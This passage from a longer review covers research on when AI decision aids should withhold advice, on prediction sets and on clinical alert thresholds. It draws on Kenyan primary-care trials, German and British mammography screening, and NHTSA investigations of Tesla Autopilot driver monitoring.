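However, the researchers had chosen the photographs so that the AI was right on exactly half of them, making its answers no better than chance. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) recommends the opposite, based on an online fact-checking experiment. Its best policy let the AI decide when the AI was confident and passed uncertain claims to people together with the AI's prediction. But showing people the predictions added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the confident cases. A designer who hides uncertain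 answers may therefore lose little, and avoids harm where those answers are close to guesses.

### Advice only when it is likely to help

Simple deferral rules use only the AI's uncertainty. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, also used the person's own answer. They asked 1,096 online workers to estimate how likely each of 50 criminal defendants was to break the terms of release before trial. In most groups, an algorithm's estimate could appear after the worker had given a first one. In one group, workers saw the algorithm's estimate only when a second model, trained on 6,250 earlier human estimates, predicted that it would be more accurate than their own. Otherwise their first estimate stood.

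| When workers saw the algorithm's estimate | Average score | Weight they gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.719 | – |
| At random times | 0.755 | 0.77 |
| Always | 0.770 | 0.32 |
| When the model expected it to help | 0.781 | 0.81 |
| Exactly when it was more accurate | 0.825 | 0.79 |

The score is one minus the squared error, and the algorithm alone scored about 0.80. The last row is an upper bound because it requires knowing what each defendant went on to do. Advising at random did no better than always advising, so the benefit came from choosing the right moments to advise, not simply from advising less.

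Selective advice also preserved workers' skill at predicting when risk was zero. The algorithm never predicted zero risk, but workers without advice did so in 10.5% of their estimates, and those estimates were more accurate than usual. Workers who always saw the algorithm's estimate almost stopped predicting zero risk, while those with selective advice continued to do so.

Among workers who received advice at random times, those who happened to see it less often gave it more weight. Noti and Chen call this a scarcity effect. The effect would make good advice more useful, but it would also increase the harm from any wrong advice the system failed to withhold.

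### How abstention affects later advice

Wolczynski and colleagues studied how people respond to later advice in a preregistered experiment with 455 online participants. Each participant made eight personal finance decisions, such as how to invest $5,000 for several years. Every question had four or five options, two of them good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's message, and then confirmed or changed their choice. They never learned whether they were right.

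For 213 participants, the AI advised every time. For the other 242, it abstained on two randomly chosen questions between the third and the sixth, showing only "No advice available." On the last two questions, it advised everyone and always recommended a good option that the participant had not chosen. The researchers counted how often participants switched to it:

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
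|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts (115 people) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else (340 people) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The self-rated experts were the quarter of participants who rated their own financial skill highest. The effect of abstention differed significantly between them and everyone else, although the fall among everyone else was not significant by itself. Participants' actual accuracy on the earlier questions did not predict how they responded to abstention. When the researchers lowered the cutoff for self-rated expertise, the difference shrank and was no longer significant.

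Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of advice more than it increased acceptance. When self-rated experts had first answered a question wrongly, those who always received advice accepted it 57% of the time early on and 41% later. Those with the abstaining AI accepted it 61% of the time early on and 67% later.

The researchers attribute this to cognitive burden, the effort of reconciling each recommendation with one's own view. When the AI abstains, people who are confident in their answers don't have to decide whether to defer to it, but people who find the question hard still have to answer it, now without help. In a later questionnaire, self-rated experts reported a burden of 2.1 on a five-point scale with the abstaining AI and 2.6 with the other AI. Everyone else reported 2.8 with both.

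Acceptance rose by roughly 15 percentage points among self-rated experts, but the researchers attribute only about 2 of those points to the burden measured by the questionnaire. Participants rated this burden after making their decisions, so those who had rejected a lot of advice may have remembered it as harder work.

The two versions of the AI also differed in how often they disagreed with participants. On two of the middle questions, the AI that always advised recommended the other good option even to people who had already chosen well. It disagreed with participants about three times in the first six questions, compared with about once for the abstaining AI. The researchers found no sign that these disagreements caused the decline, but the group that always received advice included only 55 self-rated experts.

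Wolczynski and colleagues made all the advice correct and the abstentions random to isolate people's reaction to abstention. This design deliberately excluded the main benefit of abstention, which is holding back wrong advice. It also meant that accepting advice could not mislead anyone in the experiment, but people who become more receptive after an abstention might also accept more wrong advice. Switching was not always an improvement either, because participants had already chosen a good option 62% of the time on the last two questions.

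An exploratory analysis suggests that abstention made self-rated experts more accurate on those questions, relative to everyone else. Their final accuracy was 87% with the abstaining AI and 78% with the other AI, but 6 points of that 9-point gap existed before they saw the advice.

Participants also improved less when the AI withheld correct advice. On the third to sixth questions, both groups started with about 73% right, but they finished with 83% when the AI sometimes abstained and 91% when it always advised. Over the last six questions, self-rated experts did about equally well with either AI, at 84% and 83%. Everyone else scored 84% with the abstaining AI and 92% with the one that always advised. A real abstention rule would have to withhold enough wrong advice to make up for such losses in accuracy.

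### Whether people take silence to mean "no problem"

Wolczynski and colleagues told participants that the abstaining AI gave recommendations only when they would be highly valuable. Participants could easily have taken the lack of a recommendation to mean that their first answer was fine. That inference could be dangerous in medicine, for example when mammography software gives no advice on uncertain scans.

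Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, provide the most direct test. They gave 259 American clinicians nine written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. A patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition has its own treatment. Clinicians treated the first three patients without AI. For the other six, an AI scored the likelihood of each condition from 0 to 100. One group saw every score, including the wrong ones. For the other group, the software replaced the wrong scores, and a few correct ones, with the message "the model defers to you". For the conditions on which the AI was wrong or withheld its score, the results were:

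| | No AI | Wrong score shown | Score withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Patients without the condition who received the treatment | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Patients with the condition who did not receive it | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the scores prevented the extra needless treatments (commission errors) but none of the extra missed treatments (omission errors). For patients who needed treatment, the deferral message was as harmful as a wrong score. Jabbour and colleagues point out that missed treatment may be the more harmful mistake in this illness.

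The researchers had tried to stop clinicians from inferring anything from the deferral message. After the first three cases, clinicians in the deferral group had to confirm that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition" when it defers. They also had to rate the likelihood of every condition themselves, including those with no score. Jabbour and colleagues cannot be certain that everyone fully understood what deferral meant. They suggest that clinicians may still have read it as the absence of a diagnosis, or that the conditions with visible scores came to mind more easily. The second explanation might account for the difference from the wildlife experiment, in which the AI had only one answer to withhold.

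Prior experience with decision-support tools may limit the rise in missed treatments under deferral. The rise was 2 points among the 78 clinicians who had used such a tool before and 13 points among the rest. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians.

No group worked through all nine cases without AI, so tiredness could have contributed to the missed treatments in the later cases. If tiredness had made clinicians treat less, though, needless treatments would probably have fallen too, but they did not. The software also used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold. Without them, a real system would sometimes show wrong scores and might withhold more correct ones.

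None of these experiments compared different wordings of an abstention on the same task, so the effect of wording is still mostly inferred. An abstention can mean that the case is too hard for the AI, as under Chow's rule, or that the person's answer needs no correction, as in Noti and Chen's system. "No advice available" could mean either, and a person who assumes the second when the first is true will be less careful with the cases that need the most care. A hospital could test a more explicit message, such as "The AI could not assess this patient for pneumonia. This does not rule pneumonia out." However, the clinicians' errors after a similar explanation suggest that wording alone may not be enough. The hospital could also try withholding all three scores whenever one is unreliable, so that clinicians don't focus too much on the remaining scores, although they would lose some correct advice.

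### The mix of deferred cases

Deferral also changes which cases people see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) found in *Too Much of the Same* that deferral methods trained on unbalanced data pass on a far larger share of rare-class cases than of other cases. When three methods deferred a tenth of a set of chest X-rays, they passed on 38% to 48% of the rare-class X-rays.

The researchers then had 226 lay people classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Average accuracy was 75% when the two kinds were equally common, but 65% or 66% when one kind made up 90% of the images. People made more mistakes on the common kind, the opposite of what one would expect from research on airport screening. They classified 72% of smooth galaxies correctly in the balanced set and 62% when 90% of the galaxies were smooth. An exploratory analysis suggests that after a long run of identical answers,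 people began to doubt themselves and switched to the other answer.

In the chest X-ray example, a fall of ten points would take radiologists from 85% to 75% on the deferred films, barely above the 72% at which deferral stops helping. But radiologists may have more realistic expectations about X-rays than lay people have about galaxies. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the deferred cases may be unevenly mixed, but they have not tested this.

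### Shortlists instead of silence

When a model is uncertain, it can offer a prediction set, a shortlist of possible answers, instead of withholding advice. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, tested such lists in a preregistered trial. Participants identified objects in photographs, emotions in online comments or types of proper name in sentences. Some had no help, some always saw three suggestions, and some saw lists that were longer when the model was less certain. The variable lists averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 suggestions and contained the right answer about as often as the fixed ones. On all three tasks, people were more accurate with the variable lists than with the fixed ones.

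No participants saw only the model's best answer, so the trial does not show that a list is better than ordinary advice. The trial may help explain why radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues so often followed wrong advice that came as a list of five diagnoses, since a list that always has five entries does not indicate how uncertain the model is.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, argue that the value of prediction sets for human decisions "remains elusive" because it is unclear how a guarantee about the average case relates to what a decision maker wants or does. *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) reports the first experiment on the fairness of prediction sets as a decision aid. The sets tend to miss the right answer more often for groups that are difficult for the model. Developers can correct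 this by giving those groups larger sets, but that puts the people deciding those groups' cases at a disadvantage.

A shortlist is a hard limit if people may choose only from it. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested such a limit with 1,600 people playing a wildfire-control game. An AI narrowed the actions available at each step, and the researchers tuned how much choice it left. Players with this system did about 30% better than players on their own and over 2% better than the AI alone.

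*Give Me a Choice* (2024) let participants choose from one, two, four or six actions. Those with only one made better and faster decisions but felt less autonomous than the others. Accuracy did not differ significantly between two, four and six actions. When only one action is available, the AI has in effect made the decision, so the improvement shows only that the AI was better at the task. The wildfire players still had real choices and did slightly better than the AI, which suggests that their own judgement helped.

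## Clinical deployments of alerts and operating limits

Nobody plants errors in a working clinic, so researchers must judge from the records what the right decision was.

### Prescribing alerts

Hospital software for ordering drugs has included alerts for decades. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) reviewed the early research and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. An override can be the right decision, so such rates don't prove alert fatigue, although people often cite them as proof. *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (Nanji, Slight and colleagues, 2014) found that American clinicians overrode about half of their alerts and that about half of the overrides were appropriate. The appropriate share was 92% for allergy alerts but only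 12% for alerts about kidney function. A hospital with similar figures should make its allergy alerts more selective and find out why doctors dismiss the kidney alerts.

Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested an alert that set a nearly hard limit on ordering the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that raises the risk of bleeding. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of these alerts, compared with 14% in the control group. The researchers stopped the trial early because the limit had delayed necessary treatment for four patients.

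### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda Health, the Kenyan clinic chain with red, yellow and green alerts, began with reminders that did not use AI. In 2019 and 2020, it built fixed decision trees for some common conditions into its patient records (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*). Within a year, adherence to guidelines rose from 40% to over 90%, although Penda was also making other improvements at the time. The reminders could not cover every condition seen in a general clinic. Most of Penda's patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and an internship and often has no specialist to ask.

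In 2024 Penda added AI Consult, a large language model that commented on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 of these visits. The advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of them, but clinicians changed nothing in their notes in 62%. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and clinicians adopted it at least partly in 67 of those, though follow-up found no patient harmed by it. In 118 visits the AI's advice removed or reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes.

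The AI made some mistakes because it was poorly adapted to conditions in Nairobi. For example, it flagged a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, but slightly low readings are normal at the city's altitude of about 1,800 metres.

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that clinicians no longer had to ask for advice. The software now sends the record to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the clinician finishes one of five parts: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medication. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick. Yellow appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up window that the clinician must view and acknowledge before continuing. A red alert is a soft limit, because clinicians can still leave their decision unchanged.

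NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. The clinical officer, Vyonne Njeri, thought he had a cold, but a yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate and suggested that she check his heart. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect.

### Getting the timing and thresholds right

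Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or the pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Running the check when the clinician moves on from each part of the record avoided this, but a red alert about one part could appear while the clinician was typing in the next. Acknowledging the alert counted as moving on, so the software checked the half-written entry and often produced another red alert. Testers kept getting pop-ups about unfinished entries until engineers changed the trigger.

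Penda also adjusted the alert thresholds by rewriting the AI's instructions, which define them with descriptions and examples rather than numbers. In early tests, the AI gave red alerts whenever parts of the patient's history were missing. Korom and colleagues did not consider these alerts unreasonable, but acting on all of them would have required a much fuller history than Penda's clinicians normally take. Penda made that threshold more lenient but kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and heart rate, because the choice of tests and the diagnosis depend on them. After the launch, feedback led to further changes that stopped the AI from asking for tests the clinics could not do.

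The tool's display and speed caused problems unrelated to its accuracy. The first version showed nothing when the AI flagged no concerns, so clinicians waited in case an alert was still coming. Penda added the green tick to tell them they could continue. When many clinicians began using the tool at the same time, responses became too slow to be useful. Researchers who sat with clinicians noticed this, although testing before the launch had not revealed it. Engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

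### The 2025 study

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran in "shadow mode", recording the alerts it would have given without showing them. Most deployments lack such a record of what happens when clinicians don't see the alerts.

The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians, who did not know which clinicians had AI Consult, rated the records of 5,666 of them. After the first month, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The paper's figures imply that the share of visits with a treatment error fell from about 57% to 49%, a useful reduction that still left most of the errors in place.

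In the first month, treatment errors were only 4% lower, a difference that chance could explain. Between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, so seeing the alerts made little difference to what clinicians did. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told each of them how their rate of unresolved alerts compared with others'. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Penda had also made the software faster and more reliable by then, so it is unclear how much of the fall came from better software and how much from better management. The clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved made no lasting improvement.

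The share of visits that began with a red alert, before the clinician had seen any advice on that part of the record, fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and stayed between 45% and 50% in shadow mode. Korom and colleagues interpret this as a sign that clinicians learned to avoid common mistakes. Clinicians may also have learned what to write in their notes to avoid red alerts. The physicians' ratings have the same weakness because they also relied on what clinicians wrote. Clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes, and the largest improvement was a 32% fall in errors in taking the patient's history, where it is hard to tell a better examination from a fuller note.

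The ratings also show how much the colours meant. For the final colour in each category, physicians found errors in these shares of visits:

| Final colour | Diagnosis | Treatment | Choice of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

For diagnosis and treatment, red visits were about twice as likely to contain an error as green ones. For the choice of tests, the colour did not help predict errors. The green results are more worrying, because physicians judged that a third of the treatment plans with a green tick contained an error, and a clinician who relaxes on seeing the tick will miss those. Some of these errors are a matter of opinion, however, because two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

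The study found no clear benefit to patients. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with AI Consult and 4.3% of the others said they did not feel better, a difference that chance could easily explain. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Two patients died in cases that Penda investigated. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician did not have the tool. The AI had generated alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but they were hidden from the clinician. The other was an infant with low oxygen whose clinician did have the tool. The AI had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen, but nobody knows whether the clinician saw them, because the pop-ups did not appear reliably in that first month.

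OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis, which is a reason to give more weight to the trial that followed.

### The 2026 randomised trial

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) measured AI Consult's effect on patients' health in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Researchers phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. They defined treatment failure as returning with the same symptoms, needing unplanned care elsewhere, or suffering a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or a wrong prescription. Family physicians decided which events counted as failures without knowing which group each patient was in.

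Clinicians with the tool wrote better records. In a sample of 2,000 visits, their odds of a better rating were about 70% higher for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a better written plan does not prove that they treated the patient differently. The researchers found no significant difference in the specific actions they looked at, such as prescribing antibiotics for a fever or starting treatment for high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents a patient lower with the tool, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the AI.

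Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, though, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal. The likeliest reason is that the two groups of patients came from different clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without it, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics whoever the clinician is, the group with more patients there will look worse. An invented example with two clinics shows how far this can go:

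| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3%) | 16 failures in 400 (4%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 3 failures in 400 (0.75%) | 10 failures in 1,000 (1%) |
| Both clinics | 33 failures in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 failures in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The AI group has a quarter fewer failures in each clinic but more in total, because most of its patients attend the clinic with sicker patients. The trial's statistical model accounted for differences between clinics and between clinicians, so the adjusted figure is the better guide. However, it is based on only 196 failures, and its confidence interval includes both a large benefit and a slight harm. The estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. NPR reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but did not mention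 that the actual count was slightly higher with the tool.

The trial was too small to settle whether the advice reduces failures. Its designers planned to detect a drop in failures from 2% to 1%, which is a large effect to expect from on-screen advice. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told NPR that about 139,000 patients would be needed to detect a meaningful difference. Enrolling that many at the trial's pace would take more than three years. A longer follow-up might also reveal benefits that don't appear within 14 days. If Njeri had sent the boy with the heart defect home, his cold would probably have cleared up within two weeks and the visit would have counted as a success.

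### What clinicians did with red alerts

The trial's physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the AI's advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The physicians considered the clinician's response justified in only 284 cases.

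Most red alerts gave good advice, so frequent false alarms don't easily explain the poor response. Clinicians acted on more than three-quarters of the alerts to some extent. Reviewers judged 716 responses unjustified, and at most 232 of these were outright refusals, so at least 484 came from clinicians who had followed some or all of the advice. The typical failure was probably to fix part of the problem and leave the rest. Requiring clinicians to acknowledge a pop-up ensures that they have seen the alert, but they can acknowledge three recommendations with one click.

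This is mostly under-reliance, whereas much of the experimental research focuses on over-reliance. Some of it may have been sensible, because the reviewers judged the advice from the records, and a clinician may have known that the patient could not pay for a test. In the 2025 survey, one clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and could not keep medicine down. An alert can also give safe advice that the patient does not need, so the 92% is not the positive predictive value. Njeri told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, and that the others are seldom wrong.

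### An alert after the radiologist's verdict

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each woman's scans separately. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when 12 screening sites introduced an AI system called Vara. The study, known as PRAIM, covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used the AI.

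Vara gives advice only when its confidence is high. In the AI group, it tagged 59% of examinations as normal, and radiologists could see this tag before they started reading. It rated 1.5% as highly suspicious but did not show this rating at first. The radiologist read these scans unaided, and the software showed an alert, called the safety net, only if they were about to report the scans as unsuspicious. The alert marked the suspicious area. Vara gave no advice on the remaining 39%.

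Radiologists made their own assessment before seeing any alert, which avoided many redundant alerts. The AI rated 3,959 examinations in the AI group as highly suspicious, but radiologists saw only 2,233 alerts, mainly because they had already found the other examinations suspicious. They accepted 1,077 of the alerts and changed their assessment, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses.

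About 9% of the alerts shown therefore led to a cancer diagnosis. By comparison, about 0.6% of all the women screened had one, and the alerts concerned scans that a radiologist had just judged to be clear. The true share may be higher, because some of the 1,156 rejected alerts may have pointed to real cancers that will appear in the next few years. Eisemann and colleagues write that radiologists would otherwise have missed the 204 cancers, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them anyway.

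Like cognitive forcing, the safety net makes people reach their own judgement first. Unlike participants in the heart-sounds trial, radiologists who disagree with the AI can look again at a marked spot on the image, which probably made the alerts easier to judge. Radiologists accepted only about half of the alerts, so they were not simply deferring to the AI. PRAIM had no group that saw the marks from the start, so it cannot show how much the timing mattered.

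### When radiologists choose which scans to read with AI

Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI's viewing software or their usual program, so assignment to the AI group was not random. They could already see which examinations the AI had tagged as normal, and some read those quickly in the AI's viewer, then switched programs for the rest. They did this because the AI's viewer at first could not enlarge all four images together, and because the conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had marked the scans in the same program. As a result, a larger share of the difficult examinations, and of the cancers, ended up in the group without AI.

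The researchers learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis. For each examination they estimated how likely it was that the AI group would include it, given the pair of radiologists and whether the AI had tagged it as normal. They then gave the most weight to examinations that could easily have gone either way. The correction made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
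|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After the correction, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI than without it (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%) and recalled about as many women. As in the Kenyan trial, the correction reversed the direction of one result. It is less reliable here because radiologists' own choices caused the imbalance, and no statistical method can correct for unrecorded reasons behind those choices. As a check, the researchers analysed a fictitious intervention that should have had no effect, and they found almost none. If radiologists also moved the most suspicious-looking scans to their usual program, the remaining error would probably make the AI look worse than it was.

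Finding more cancers does not necessarily save more lives. Ductal carcinoma in situ accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. This is an early growth that has not spread into surrounding tissue and in some women never would. The increase in invasive cancers was 0.4 per 1,000 and could be due to chance. Researchers will know more after two or three years, when they can see whether fewer women in the AI group develop cancer between screenings.

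### What a "normal" tag does to attention

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds on those with no tag. This does not show that the AI saved time, because the software could not record reading times in the group without AI, and clear scans are quicker to read regardless. The normal tag probably encouraged faster reading, since the viewer presented these examinations one after another in a separate list.

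The tag saves time, but it could also lead to omission errors. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that it may "exploit automation bias" to reduce needless recalls, but radiologists who dismiss harmless findings more readily may also dismiss cancers. The raw counts give some reason for concern. Among examinations that the AI had tagged as normal, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in 154,891, or 13 per 100,000. In the other group, where no radiologist used the AI's viewer to submit a report, they found 25 in 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. The cancer counts are small, and different radiologists contributed to each group, so the gap may have nothing to do with the tag, but it is worth checking in the follow-up.

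The researchers also calculated the effect of having no radiologist read the examinations tagged as normal. The number of readings would fall by 57%, and the cancer detection rate would still be 16.7% higher than without AI. The tag would then become an operating limit within which the AI decides alone. These figures are not trial results, and they assume that radiologists would read the remaining scans as well as they do now. But a much higher share of those scans would contain cancers, and the galaxy experiment found that the mix of cases can itself change how accurately people judge them.

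### A threshold that fails in the next clinic

A threshold that works on one set of scans may not work on another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with Google's mammography AI. In a study of past scans from 115,973 British women, the AI found more cancers than the first human reader. The researchers then ran it at 12 London sites in the winter of 2023–24 without showing staff the results, using thresholds based on scans from around 2016.

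Within two weeks, the thresholds proved too low. At one screening service, the AI would have recalled 11.3% of women, while the first human reader recalled 3.8%. At the other, it would have recalled 12.3%, compared with the reader's 5.3%. The AI distinguished cancers from healthy tissue as accurately overall as in the earlier study, but its scores had shifted upwards, so the old cut-off flagged many more healthy women. New equipment was one likely cause. In the earlier study, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model of one manufacturer's machine and 6.3% of those scanned on the older model.

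The researchers raised the thresholds to bring the AI's recall rate to no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. At the first service the AI's rate fell to 6.7%, which met the target. At the second it fell only to 10%, more than five points above the first reader's. Recall rates are a rough guide, but they are available immediately, whereas it can take years to learn which cancers a threshold missed. No patient was affected, because the AI's results stayed hidden. A hospital that used the same AI without such a trial period would have discovered the problem only after recalling too many patients.

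A new threshold is not always enough. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial AI on 22,673 scans from a Swiss screening programme that used machines from three manufacturers. The AI gives each examination a score from 0 to 100. The researchers compared a single threshold for all machines with a separate one for each:

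| | Siemens | GE | Philips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median score | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Scans flagged at a single threshold of 23 | 23.5% | 22.7% | 5.0% |
| Known cancers missed at that threshold | 2 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 12 of 33 |
| Best threshold for the machine | 37 | 30 | 16 |
| Scans flagged at that threshold | 12.9% | 17.2% | 8.4% |
| Known cancers missed at that threshold | 4 of 62 | 2 of 20 | 8 of 33 |

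With a single threshold, the AI would have missed more than a third of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening on the Philips machine. A radiologist used to Siemens scans, where a score of 10 is typical, could easily take a Philips score of 16 as reassuring, although the AI should raise an alert at that score. Separate thresholds cut the number of flagged scans by nearly a third overall, but the AI still missed 8 of those 33 cancers on the Philips machine. Real performance may be worse, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same scans.

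The researchers suspect that the AI had seen too few Philips scans in training, though differences in image processing could also be responsible. The manufacturer had licensed the AI for all three machines, and the screening programme did not know about the differences beforehand. In such cases, the researchers recommend considering a hard limit, which would prevent the AI from being used with that machine.

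The sample operating envelope for chest X-rays allowed the AI to be used on a new machine once the AI had passed a test on 500 local films. In breast screening, a test of 500 scans would be enough to notice a shift in scores. At the single threshold, the AI would flag about 118 of 500 Siemens scans but only 25 of 500 Philips scans. The test would be far too small to show whether the AI misses cancers, because there would be only two or three cancers among 500 women. A programme could add stored scans of known cancers from the same machine, if it has enough of them.

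The programme would also have to repeat the test after each update. During PRAIM alone, the manufacturer updated the AI's models three times. Checking that one threshold suits every group of patients takes still more data. Kelly and colleagues estimate that this check requires 10,000 to 15,000 examinations for each group. Their two services together collected fewer than that in about two months, so most clinics would have to pool their results with others.

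## Accident investigations and safety records: cars, aircraft and air-defence missiles

Crash investigators can often tell to the second when a warning sounded and what the person did next, because modern cars and aircraft record both. Hospital records, by contrast, often don't make clear whether a doctor saw an alert. However, crash investigators mostly study journeys that ended badly, and they already know what the driver or pilot should have done.

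Kahn and colleagues base their account of automation bias on three case histories. They use Tesla's driver assistance to illustrate the role of the user, Airbus and Boeing aircraft the role of technical design, and two American air-defence systems the role of the organisation. Investigators of the Tesla crashes, and some later researchers on the air-defence cases, blamed design more than this division suggests.

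### An alert that watched the driver's hands

Tesla's Autopilot keeps its distance from the car ahead and steers within the lane. It is a level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road throughout. For years the car monitored attention mainly by sensing the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, and gave a visual alert and then a chime if it detected none. The driver in the first fatal American crash involving Autopilot, in 2016, ignored several of these alerts before the car hit a white trailer that it had failed to distinguish from the bright sky. Tesla responded by disabling Autopilot for the rest of the drive when a driver ignored the alerts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, then closed its investigation without identifying a defect trend.

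Seven years later, NHTSA reached a different conclusion. Its *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) summarises a second investigation, which covered 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489 of them, for example because the data were insufficient, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard.

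For 109 of the frontal crashes in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), investigators could work out when the hazard came into view. It was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of them, including 19 in which it was visible for more than ten. Among 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

These drivers had nevertheless met Tesla's criteria for attention. The Drive's *Tesla Nearing Recall for Autopilot as Feds Escalate Investigation* describes 11 crashes in which the car had registered the driver's hands on the wheel. Nine of the cars gave no attention alert until the last minute before impact, and four gave none at all. Unlike the 2016 driver, many of these drivers had few or no alerts to ignore. The system missed their inattention because a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while looking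 elsewhere, a problem that a louder alert would not have fixed.

Steering by hand could also switch off part of the system without the driver realising. In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA studied most closely, pressure on the wheel seems to have cancelled the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. In 43 of these cases, the car crashed within five seconds. Other manufacturers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed lane-keeping automatically. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving.

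Another 145 crashes happened when cars lost their grip, usually on wet roads. Tesla advised drivers not to use Autopilot in such conditions, but the software did not prevent it.

The investigation does not give a crash rate. Tesla's cars send automatic reports mainly for crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police involve airbags. Investigators could therefore show that one kind of avoidable crash kept happening, but not how common it was.

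### Did the recall help?

NHTSA soon began to examine whether the alerts and suspensions in Tesla's December 2023 recall worked. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) reports that each suspension lasted a week and lists other changes. The car monitored drivers more closely just after they switched Autopilot on, and when they approached traffic lights or other traffic controls off the highway. Tesla also added a setting that made steering by hand cancel the cruise control as well, so that the car would slow noticeably. On recalled cars this setting was off by default, and drivers could change it while driving.

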